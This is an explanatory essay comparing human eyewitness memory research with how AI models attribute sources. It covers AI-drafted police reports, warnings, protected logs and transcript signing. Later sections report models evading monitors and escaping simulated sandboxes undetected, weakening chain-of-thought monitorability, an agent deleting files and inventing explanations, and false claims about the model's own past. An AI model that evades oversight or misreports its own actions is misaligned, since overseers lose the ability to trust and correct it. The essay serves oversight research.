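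The study had no control group, but it shows how participants used GPT-4. Some submitted a statement that GPT-4 had written entirely, others edited its text, and others wrote their own and asked it only to improve the language. A reader of all 28 statements would have no obvious way to tell which words came from the witnesses.

### Forgetting who had the idea

The writers may not be able to tell either. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people proposed solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. They came up with each idea, in a few keywords, either alone or with a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence about it, again either alone or with the chatbot. Each person ended up with 40 sentences, which covered every combination of sources.

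About six days later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they said they remembered working on a solution, they had to say where the idea and the wording came from. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often they were right about the sources.

| Idea from | Sentence written | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
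|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| The chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| The person | With the chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| The chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The worst result, 37.7%, is well below the 50% expected by chance. When participants had written up a chatbot's idea in their own words, they usually claimed the idea as their own.

The second session showed participants the sentence but not the original keywords, so anyone who had forgotten where the idea came from could infer it from the wording. That inference is right only when the idea and the sentence have the same source, which may explain the pattern in the table. Over half of the participants mentioned using the writing style as a clue. The source monitoring account of human memory predicts this kind of error.

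Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for chatbot ideas they had written up alone and 85 for work done entirely alone. For those chatbot ideas, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. They also overestimated their overall accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The ideas were only a few words long and the problems did not matter to anyone's job, so people may remember more about documents they care about. But professional drafts often mix sources in the same way, as when an AI suggests a point and a person rewrites it. An investigator who asks a week later which parts came from the AI should expect confident mistakes, especially about rewritten points.

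### Police reports that begin as an AI draft

Police officers in several US states now sign reports that began as AI drafts. Investigations of this practice can show how the software works and what records it leaves, but not whether a draft changed what an officer remembers, because nobody tested the officers' memory or compared these officers with colleagues who wrote without AI.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, used public records and manuals to examine Axon's Draft One. The product uses a version of ChatGPT to draft a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. It does not use the video, so it leaves bracketed gaps where the officer can add what the audio missed. The officer edits the draft and signs a statement that it matches their recollection.

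That signature depends on the same memory that the draft may have influenced. An officer who remembers the incident clearly can correct the text, but one who has forgotten a detail may take it from the draft and then find that the draft matches their memory. The same can happen to someone who approves meeting notes after reading them.

When EFF published its investigation, Axon's Draft One did not keep the original draft, which disappeared once the officer had copied it and closed the window. An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that this was "by design", to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches". The officer would then have to remember which words came from the AI, and Zindulka and colleagues' results suggest that this memory would be unreliable.

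Some departments could not say which reports had been drafted with the software. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list those reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, puts a disclosure at the bottom of each AI-drafted report, and a search for that disclosure found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

California has since required such records. GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), a bill-tracking entry, dates the law to 10 October 2025. Police must disclose their use of AI in a report and keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final version. A California Legislature analysis defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by AI". According to *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a summary by the law firm LCW, the software must also record who used it and who made changes,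 and an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. Before the bill passed, EFF argued that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply.

With the first draft on file, a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed. But if the officer left a sentence unchanged, the draft can't show whether they remembered the event that way or took the detail from the AI. An account the officer wrote before reading the draft would be better evidence of what they remembered. Some products may already create one as part of their normal use, since FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that designs vary and that officers sometimes supply the information themselves.

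### Does reading the draft change memory?

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far, reported in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the same people read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors significantly impaired participants' memory of the incident and changed how they viewed it, particularly among people who identified strongly with the police.

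This independently supports the idea that a written AI account can mislead people without any conversation. It applies only partly to the drafting problem, because the participants had read about the incident but had not been there. Someone who was there would also remember sights and sounds, which could help them reject a false sentence, but an officer may attend several similar incidents in a shift and confuse them. The participants also didn't have to edit or sign the report they read, and editing could make a writer either more careful or more attached to the text.

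A second reader is unlikely to solve the problem. Adams and colleagues asked 92 police supervisors, with an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, to assess 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had written 20 of them with Draft One, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the technology. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying those 20. They rated the Draft One reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile, but approved them as often as the others.

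The accuracy ratings are the supervisors' impressions, not a count of errors, and the difference was only just significant on one of several measures. Supervisors approved only about 22% of each kind of report, which doesn't suggest careless signing. Still, they had not witnessed the incidents, so they could judge whether a report was plausible but not whether it matched what the officer saw. Adams and colleagues also found that supervisors noticed the AI reports were less complete, a flaw that is predictable because the software works only from a transcript, and that this did not affect approval.

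Doctors face a similar choice with AI scribes, which draft notes of a patient's visit for the doctor to approve. Adams, in a research summary that the ACLU quotes, cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues that found that the scribes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. We can't tell from the time saved whether doctors catch a false symptom in a note or come to remember the patient reporting it.

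### Invented details and leading questions

A false detail in an AI's account can come from the question or from the AI. In the robbery experiment, the question about the camera introduced the getaway car, and the chatbot then added that the camera had probably filmed the car and possibly the robbers' faces. In Zhou and colleagues' study, some participants asked GPT-4 which details they might have missed. That question contains no falsehood, but GPT-4's only information about the event was what they had typed, so any new fact it offered would have been a guess. Neutral wording removes only the errors that come from the question.

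When people ask an AI agent to explain its own failure, the answer can repeat a suggestion in the question or give an invented explanation. Suppose an agent has deleted a customer's files, and a manager asks, "Why did you panic and ignore the order to stop?" The question assumes that the agent panicked and that there was an order to ignore. If the agent apologises for both, the apology is not evidence of either, because the agent may only be repeating the question. "What happened to the files?" is a better question, but the agent may still invent a cause. When Cetoli's program swapped words in models' answers, one model blamed a typo by the user, although nobody had suggested that explanation.

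A log of the agent's commands can show whether it deleted the files, and the transcript can show whether anyone told it to stop, but neither can confirm that it panicked. If the manager reads the log first, later reads a false explanation from the agent and then relies on memory, they are in much the same position as Spearing and colleagues' participants, who read an accurate account one day and a faulty one the next.

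## Trials of ways to prevent or undo the error

Psychologists have tried to protect witnesses from false accounts, or to undo the effects afterwards, by warning them about misinformation, asking them where a memory came from, and recording what they remember before anyone can influence it. Researchers have tested these methods much less on language models and on people who review AI output, so most applications to oversight are still proposals.

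### Warnings before and after misinformation

*How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) describes a 1982 experiment in which researchers told some participants that the police cadet who had written a report was inexperienced. This helped participants who heard it before reading the report, but not those who heard it afterwards. A witness who knows in advance that a report may be wrong can check it against memory while reading, but one who finds out later may no longer be able to separate the report from the event.

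In later experiments, late warnings worked better. Blank and Launay pooled 25 papers in which people received a warning after the misinformation, right before the memory test. The table shows the average share of original details that people remembered correctly in experiments that compared warned and unwarned groups.

| | Misled | Control |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 51.5% | 74.7% |
| Warning just before the test | 63.3% | 71.4% |

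The gap between the misled and control groups shrank from about 23 percentage points to 8, so roughly a third of the effect remained. Blank and Launay also give a figure of 43%, which they calculated from odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the odds ratio divides the control group's odds by the misled group's. The warnings reduced it from 3.40 to 1.47, and 1.47 is 43% of 3.40. But an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so this division makes the remaining effect look larger than it is. On a logarithmic scale, where no effect is zero, the remaining share is

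ln(1.47) / ln(3.40) ≈ 0.31

which again is about a third.

A warning given after people have read the misinformation can only change how they search their memory and what they report. It can't bring back a memory that no longer exists, so much of the original memory must have survived in these experiments. Some of the gain on two-option tests may have come from elimination, because anyone who distrusts the suggested option will pick the right one, but few of the pooled results came from such tests.

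Some warnings did nothing and others eliminated the misinformation effect. The most effective ones explained why the misinformation was there, including the purpose of the experiment, and left no reliable effect. But just three papers tested them, and their advantage over other warnings was only marginally significant in Blank and Launay's more cautious analysis.

Warnings that said only that errors were possible were not reliably less effective than more definite ones. This is encouraging for reviewers of AI summaries, who rarely know whether a particular summary is wrong. However, *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study in which warnings about specific items worked much better than general ones. Anyone who knew enough to give a reviewer such a specific warning could usually correct the summary instead.

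In their review, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe the evidence comparing early and late warnings as mixed. A 2020 study by Jessica Karanian and colleagues found that the two improved accuracy by similar amounts. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports that the study also found early warnings helped people who had to testify repeatedly. But other studies in the review found that early warnings wore off after long delays, and that late warnings could fail when people had encountered the misinformation more than once.

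More detailed instructions look promising. In the 2024 trial *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*, the instructions reduced the effect and made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. *Protecting against misinformation* tested three remedies on pairs of witnesses who had unknowingly seen different versions of a crime and then discussed it. An extended warning eliminated the influence of the partner's version, while the other two remedies only reduced it.

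One proposal based on these findings is to warn reviewers of AI-written summaries how errors get in, for example that "the software works from audio and fills in what it can't hear". The warning would appear when they approve the text and again when they later rely on their memory of the event. The experiments that Blank and Launay pooled gave each person only one warning, so they can't show whether a notice still works when someone sees it fifty times a week.

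A warning seems necessary but not sufficient for models to notice edits to their reasoning. The four reasoning models that Napa and colleagues tested noticed edits at chance level without a warning, and usually only slightly above chance with one. Napa and colleagues also cite informal experiments by Cywiński and colleagues in which models rarely flagged edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected their decisions.

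Warnings can also make a model abandon its genuine output. In Wang and colleagues' test, a warning about tampering made Claude Opus 4.5 abandon about 11 more of every 100 genuine answers. If one earlier answer in 100 were false, a permanent warning would, at that rate, make the model abandon about 11 extra genuine answers for every false one it could catch. Warning a model makes more sense when there is already some reason to suspect tampering.

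### Asking where a memory came from

Lindsay and Johnson's experiment with pictures showed that asking witnesses whether they saw a detail or only read about it reduces the misinformation effect. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues used a related method on false memories of whole childhood events (*Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, 2021).

In *Unringing the bell*, participants' parents helped the researchers come up with plausible events that had never happened, and each participant then attended three interviews. In the minimal suggestion condition, the interviewer built rapport and said the events came from the parents. In the massive suggestion condition, the interviewer also had participants picture the events, praised any details they produced and urged them to try harder to remember.

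To reverse the false memories, the interviewer first reminded participants that what seems like a memory can come from a photograph or a family story. Participants then heard how people reconstruct memories and learned that repeated interviews can create false ones.

| Share of false events remembered | Minimal suggestion | Massive suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| First interview | About 15% | About 25% |
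| Third interview | 27% | 56% |
| After the reversal | About 15% | About 25% |

The method reversed the increase in false memories from the repeated interviews, but didn't remove those that participants had already reported in the first interview. Some participants may also have kept a false memory and become more careful about reporting it. General caution can't explain the whole result, because true memories fell less than false ones. A year later, false memories remained for only 5% of the false events, but by then the researchers had told everyone which events were invented.

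A reviewer could similarly be asked, "Do you remember the team agreeing to this, or did you read it in the summary?" This is also a proposal, and it may not work well when the sources are mixed. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study had to name the source of each idea, and they still usually claimed a chatbot's idea as their own if they had written it up themselves.

A model's answer about where a claim came from is often easier to check than a person's. An investigator can ask the model to quote the passage behind the claim and identify the message containing it, then search the transcript for the quotation. If it isn't there, the claim may have come from training or from a part of the conversation that the software has since removed, or it may have no source. Asking for a quotation is safer than relying on the model's description of the source, because Sutradhar and Roger found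 that further training can make a model less open about its sources.

Undoing the error can also be easier with a model. If the false claim is only in the conversation, a developer can restart from the message before it, which nobody can do with a witness. The developer also has to remove any summaries or saved notes that repeat the claim. False claims learned in training are harder to remove, as Tian and Rizoiu found when they retrained models on the truth.

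### Early records and neutral questions

Investigators can also ask a witness for an account before anyone else can influence it. This gives the witness practice at remembering and leaves a record that later suggestions can't change. ChatCharlie, the chatbot that took early accounts from witnesses, helped them practice remembering.

It is less clear that practice at recalling an event protects people from misinformation. Some earlier experiments found that an early test made witnesses more suggestible, a result called retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* found no significant effect of early testing in either direction. The better reason to take an early account is therefore that an investigator can compare it with what the witness says later, even if the witness has come to believe something else.

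The same applies to confidence. If the police write down a witness's certainty immediately after the identification, a later "good, you identified the suspect" can't change that record. *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later*, a meta-analysis of studies like Wells and Bradfield's, again found that feedback distorted witnesses' later reports. New Jersey's highest court in 2011 and Oregon's in 2012 drew on this research when they revised their assumptions about such reports. The Oregon case concerned Samuel Lawson, whom Sheryl Hilde came to remember as the gunman.

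A related safeguard is blind administration, in which the person running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is and so can't reveal it through a pause, a leading question or a word of praise. This doesn't protect the witness from what they heard before the lineup. Another officer can still give them feedback afterward, so the police also need to record the witness's confidence immediately.

Both safeguards suggest ways of questioning a model after an incident. One investigator could read the logs and write down what they show, while a second, who hasn't seen them, asks the model neutral questions.

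Leading questions can produce false confessions, which also makes true confessions weaker evidence. Suppose that, when asked a leading question, a model admits to deleting a file in 95% of the cases where it did so and in 30% of those where it didn't. If both cases are equally common, 76% of its admissions will be true. If a neutral question lowers these rates to 90% and 5%, the model will admit to slightly fewer of its real deletions, but about 95% of its admissions will be true.

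An investigator can also measure how the wording of a question affects a model's answer. Because a basic chat model keeps no memory between requests, the investigator can send it the same transcript several times with a different final question each time. This wouldn't work with a human witness, who would remember the first question when hearing the second. The investigator might ask the model once why it deleted the files deliberately, and once why it deleted them by accident. If the model accepts both premises, neither answer is useful evidence of what happened. These procedures are proposals too, but they are easy to test on incidents where investigators already know the answer.

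### Judging before seeing the AI's version

A reviewer can write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's output. For example, someone who attended a meeting might note the three or four main decisions before opening the AI's summary. Their notes could still contain mistakes, but not ones caused by the summary.

In the closest trial, *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Some had to record a provisional judgement before they saw the tool's findings. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They also found its advice less useful. The task did not take them longer.

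Making a first judgement does make people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the AI is usually right, a reviewer who sticks to their first answer will reject a lot of good advice. When the reviewer and the AI disagree, it seems better to check the recording or ask someone else than to accept the reviewer's first answer automatically. The radiologists could look at the X-ray again, whereas someone reviewing a meeting summary may have only their memory.

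Writing first notes before reading an AI draft could take more time than the AI saves. AI scribes that draft doctors' notes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of appointments. If each appointment lasts half an hour, that is about 49 seconds per patient, so a doctor who first spends a minute writing down the main symptoms saves no time. A clinic or police department could ask for first notes only on a random sample of cases, or only on the most important facts. A sample would show how often the drafts and the first notes disagree, but it would not protect the doctor's memory in the other cases.

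Developers who collect preference labels could use the same idea to check their records. They could hide the recorded choice and ask the rater to choose again, but this would produce many false alarms, because people often choose differently the second time. Suppose a bug has reversed 20 of 1,000 labels and raters repeat their real choice 68% of the time, as they did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*:

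- 14 of the 20 wrong labels would conflict with the new choice.
- 314 of the 980 correct labels would conflict with it as well.

The second choice would catch far more of the errors than the 9% that Wu's raters noticed, but only about 4% of the conflicts would come from the bug. It would be simpler to keep an independent log of what each rater clicked and compare it with the database.

### Guided interviews

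People can sometimes detect that their choice has been swapped for another if someone helps them recall how they made it. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the Lund group's experiment with swapped photographs, but an interviewer helped participants describe some of their choices in detail. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with at most 26% in the original experiment.

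Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people can gain access to their decision processes with the right kind of effort. But the interview may only have improved people's memory of their choice. Anyone who spends several minutes describing a choice will pay more attention to the chosen face and remember it better, even if the reasons they give are wrong. To notice a swap, people need to remember which face they picked, but they don't need to know why they picked it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the interview can detect false records than that it can uncover people's real reasons.

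The interviewer's technique matters a great deal, because guided interviews and the suggestive interviews in Oeberst and colleagues' study both encourage people to picture a past event in detail. Interviewers in that study suggested an event to participants and pressed them to remember it, whereas in a guided interview the content has to come from the participant. An untrained manager trying to help an employee remember a meeting could easily suggest what happened and press the employee to remember it.

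A long interview may be less useful with a model than with a person. Claude Opus 4.5 did get much better at identifying planted reasoning when it was allowed to reason before answering, which looks similar to the human result. But a model can also write a detailed description of a decision process that never took place, so investigators should not treat the length or detail of its account as a sign that it is true. Each description also becomes part of the transcript the model reads next, so an early confabulation can shape later answers. Investigators could prevent this by asking follow-up questions in separate copies of the conversation.

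### Marking who wrote what

Role labels partly replace the source monitoring that people have to do, but applications can mislabel text and models don't always rely on the labels. Training models to recognise text that someone else planted has so far brought only modest gains. Changes to the software around the model may be more reliable.

One proposal is for the company that runs a model to sign its output. When the model finishes a message, the company's server would calculate a short code from the text and a secret key, then send the code to the application with the message. When the application returned the transcript with its next request, the server would recalculate the code. If someone had changed a word, the codes would not match, and the server could label the passage as supplied by the developer. Anthropic's check on returned reasoning already protects the messages before the reasoning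 in a similar way.

A signature can show that a model wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence is true. It also wouldn't help much if the model ignored the new label, so developers would have to test for that. Evaluators who plant text in their tests would need an exception.

Agents' saved notes need similar marks, since the memory systems that Ding and Wu tested sometimes lost the source of a claim. A memory system could store a link to the original message with each note, which would take little space. Xu similarly proposes recording the origin of each shared cache outside the model.

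### Protected logs

A log of what an agent did is the nearest equivalent to a video of the crime. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring can use a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts investigating past incidents as part of oversight. Such an investigation depends on a record that neither the agent nor a worried employee could have changed.

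Computer security has a standard way to make changes visible, called a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. Each entry e in the log gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone edits entry 5, its code and the codes of all later entries change. That person could hide the edit by recalculating them all, so the latest code has to be copied regularly to a separate computer that the agent and its operators can't alter. An investigator can then recalculate the chain and check whether it still produces the copied code.

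To help answer questions after an incident, such a log would need to contain the exact text the model received and wrote, who supplied each passage, every command the agent ran, and the result of each command. A program outside the agent's control should write the log, because an agent that writes its own can leave something out or describe it wrongly, and the hash chain would preserve the false entry.

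Logs of this kind are expensive to store and may contain private conversations, so companies have reasons to delete them. But if a company keeps copies for only 30 days, which is OpenAI's default for stored responses, an investigator who learns of a problem after two months must rely on the people involved and on the model's explanations. A company could compromise by keeping the complete text for a short time and the commands and hash codes for longer. An investigator couldn't recover a deleted message from its hash code, but could use the code to check whether a copy that turns up later is genuine.

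Protected logs are also only a proposal, because no trial has shown that investigators who have them reach better conclusions about AI incidents. Unlike warnings and source questions, they don't require the model or the reviewer to notice anything.

### Reasoning as a record

A reasoning model's chain of thought is a kind of early record, because the model writes it before anyone asks for an explanation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs.

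This record is becoming less complete. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the UK institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested leading models before release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; the limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

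If a model can do that much without writing it down, it may have done a lot of thinking even when its chain of thought is short. An investigator who reads the whole record may not find the step that mattered, just as a witness's first statement can leave out something the witness knew.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI said leading models scored surprisingly low on tests of this ability, and called that good news for monitoring. In the December study, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they had difficulty sustaining this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were instructed to leave the content out, so the study doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

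Monitoring only actions also has weaknesses. The institute asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off.

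A monitor has to detect an escape while the agent is working. If it misses one, an investigator with more time and a specific question can still examine the escape later, if the log recorded it accurately. According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. This makes it riskier to rely on the chain of thought as the only account of why a model acted, and more important to save the commands and messages that can confirm or contradict that account.

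## Arguments over whether human memory research applies to models

In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) made an early case for borrowing from memory research. They proposed replacing "hallucination", the usual name for facts that a model invents, with terms from psychology such as source amnesia, which in people means forgetting where information came from. In their example, the small model LLaMA-2 7B described detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then cited a paper that does not exist. They accepted that such terms are metaphors but hoped that methods that help people would also help models.

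The LLaMA-2 example also shows how the metaphor can mislead. A person with source amnesia once knew the source, so a reminder may help them recall it. LLaMA-2 may never have learned which documents its description came from, so a reminder might not help.

Critics object to how researchers interpret such results. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait. Psychologists validate a test on a particular human population, and it may not measure the same thing outside that population. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that people's and models' answers differed notably when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning. This was true even of CENTAUR,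 a model trained specifically on people's responses in psychology experiments. They were arguing against using models in place of human participants, but their advice to check each new application against human data applies here too.

### Four tests of transfer

Whether a human finding "applies" to models depends on how much has to match. It helps to separate four tests, each of which asks for more than the one before:

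1. The same behaviour appears in models.
2. The same conditions make it stronger or weaker.
3. The same mechanism produces it.
4. The same remedy works.

Some models, like some people, will defend an answer they rejected if it is presented as their choice. One of Wu's human raters chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain the name "morning star". The next page presented the other answer as the rater's choice, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. DeepSeek-V3 also defended an answer it had rejected, but most of Wu's models almost never did so when the rejected answer was calmly attributed to them, so the behaviour is not a general property of language models.

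Passing a test may also be weak evidence if the model's training data described the experiment. That data includes textbook accounts of the stop sign and swapped photograph experiments, so a model could reproduce the published result, or resist the false detail, because the set-up matches those accounts. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) lists this contamination among the hazards of testing models with tools from psychology, along with models' lack of lived experience. New test material reduces the problem, because textbooks don't give the right response to a sentence in which "scarf" has replaced "the", or to a planted preference for blockbusters over indie games.

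The second test gives mixed results. Credible sources mislead people more, and the same is true of recent models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, exam questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. However, in *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert hardly mattered to seven smaller and older models. The models agreed with the user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and the claimed expertise changed any model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage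 points. Models may have changed since then, or they may treat a user's claimed expertise differently from a source's record of accuracy.

Other conditions match less well between people and models. Time alone does not change a transcript. Weak preferences made some of Wu's models easier to mislead, as they probably do people, but did not make Claude Opus 4.5 worse at noticing planted text.

For the third test, the strongest argument for transfer is that people and models both infer where information came from. In the source monitoring account, people infer a memory's source from qualities such as its vividness. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found something similar when Llama 3.1 70B judged whether it had written one-sentence news summaries. The model put the probability at 85–88% for its own summaries, and about as high for summaries by the version of the model without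 chat training. It put the probability close to zero for summaries by people, and at only 5% for summaries it had written while playing a pirate. It seems to have judged whether a text resembled its usual style, which is a reasonable cue but can lead it to claim another model's text or fail to recognize its own.

The model was not simply claiming any text that it found easy to predict. It disclaimed famous passages that it knew almost by heart. G. suggests that it compares two explanations of a text, as in a likelihood ratio:

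LR = P(text | I wrote it) / P(text | someone else wrote it)

The evidence for this is correlational, and G. did not identify the parts of the model that would carry out the comparison. "Infers the source from cues" describes a real similarity between people and models, but it is too general to predict much. It also describes a spam filter, which no one expects to respond to the same remedies as an eyewitness. Models also rely on role labels, a cue with no close human counterpart, and some models represent these labels internally as a mark of source.

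The fourth test matters most for oversight, and a few remedies have partly passed it. The interviewers in *Unringing the bell* reversed false memories partly by explaining how such memories arise. Explaining how tampering works also helped Claude Opus 4.5 detect planted turns earlier in a conversation. This doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because a remedy can work for different reasons in people and in models.

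The side effects are also similar in people and models. People who distrust a source reject its correct information along with its errors. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off in models when they included questions that a model had got wrong and let the user or another source supply the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% of the time compared with 78%), but it also followed credible sources much less often (27% compared with 98%). Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates. A developer who measures only how often a model gives way to users could mistake a general reluctance to change answers for good judgement.

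### How a transcript differs from a memory

Human memory fades, and people partly rebuild it each time they recall an event, whereas a transcript stays exact until someone edits or shortens it. A model is therefore easier to protect from ordinary misinformation because it can reread the original, although models sometimes fail to find or use it.

A misled witness usually keeps much of the original memory, which is why the modified test showed only a small loss and why warnings help even after the misinformation. But if someone rewrites a line in a transcript, the model has no original left to retrieve, so warnings and patient interviews can't bring it back.

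What counts as a model's own output also depends partly on software. No label can make a person experience a memory as someone else's, but a developer can do roughly this to a model by changing one field in a message. Changing that field can matter even when the words stay the same. In the test by Kumaran and colleagues, telling Gemma that its first answer was another model's had a large effect, whereas a similar label made much less difference to the people in Cochran's experiment with altered statements.

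Copies of a model raise a problem that investigators of human witnesses face in a milder form. Two witnesses who agree are convincing because they would probably not make the same mistake independently. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent witnesses to 1 for witnesses who are always wrong together. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

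(p² + c) / (p² + (1 − p)² + 2c), where c = ρp(1 − p)

If two witnesses each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is 94% likely to be right. That falls to 86% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 80% if it is 1, when the second witness adds nothing. Human witnesses who talk to each other are not independent, but police can interview them separately before they talk. Separating two copies of a model helps less, because they share the same training and usually read the same transcript. An investigator would have to measure the correlation on incidents with known answers before treating ten matching replies as stronger evidence than one.

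Disagreement between copies of a model is more informative than agreement. If several copies read the same transcript and each gives a different reason for deleting a file, the transcript probably doesn't show what the reason was, and at most one of their explanations can be complete and correct.

### Does a model have a past of its own?

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is told to think of an object. They argue that, unlike a person, the chatbot never commits to an object and instead produces each answer to fit the ones before it. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the chatbot regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

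"Role play with large language models" uses the game of 20 questions to illustrate a general view, drawn partly from the writer Janus, that a language model is a simulator that can play any number of characters, or simulacra. At each point in a conversation, the model maintains a "superposition" of the characters consistent with the text so far. The paper describes this as "role-play all the way down". On this view, when a model makes a false statement about the past, the model itself is neither honestly mistaken nor lying, though a character it plays can appear to be either.

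*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* later tested the idea with a menu of ten numbered options. Models told only to choose secretly had no choice to recall, and their later answers were spread across the options. Once a model had named an option, its later preference followed that option in about 99% of continuations. The paper does not conclude that models can't keep a hidden choice. Shanahan and colleagues also note that the problem is easy to avoid by letting the chatbot write the object down in a monologue that the player can't see. A reasoning model's chain of thought can do this.

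Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the character view to models that have been trained as assistants. They argue that this later training refines one character, the Assistant, and that it makes sense to reason about the character's beliefs and goals in human terms, even if the same isn't true of the network that produces it. Their view helps explain why models give false accounts of the past that nobody suggested to them. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. People in the training text own laptops and wear blazers, so a character based on them may claim to as well.

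The rival view is that training as an assistant changes how a model relates to its text. G. and Lindsey call this a move from simulation to "enaction". A base model predicts text it can't affect, but an assistant's outputs become its next inputs, so it benefits from recognising them as its actions. Their main evidence is that chat models are more certain when they read their own text. They tracked this effect through the training of OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints. The base model hardly showed it. After training on example answers, the model showed it only for text in the assistant's role. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

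G. and Lindsey point out that the first two of those stages do not require the model to learn from its own outputs. The effect can therefore begin before the model has practised acting, perhaps just because developers train it so heavily on assistant turns. This weakens the inference that a model that recognises text is treating it as its own action.

Experiments on a model's stored internal states give better evidence that it can draw on a past not recorded in the transcript. In *Latent Introspection*, researchers added an idea to a model's cached results, switched off the interference and only then asked about it. With the right prompt, detection accuracy reached 84%. The model must have been using traces of its earlier activity, because the transcript contained no sign of the idea. Lindsey's experiment with the planted word "bread" also suggests that models use such traces. The traces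 are not memories of another conversation, and if an application sends the model an edited transcript, the model will normally compute new traces from the edited text.

The two views are closer than they sound. Jack Lindsey is an author of papers on both sides, and G. argues that what Llama recognises as its own is the Assistant character's writing. Marks and colleagues expect that the character view could become less accurate as companies add more training after the base model, though they had not noticed this during 2025. They also report a result that a simple version of that view does not predict. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's sentence about a coin toss that would decide between a task the model liked and one it disliked. The model favoured the outcome that led to the task it liked. The base model showed no such preference, so training as an assistant had also affected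 how the model wrote the user's lines.

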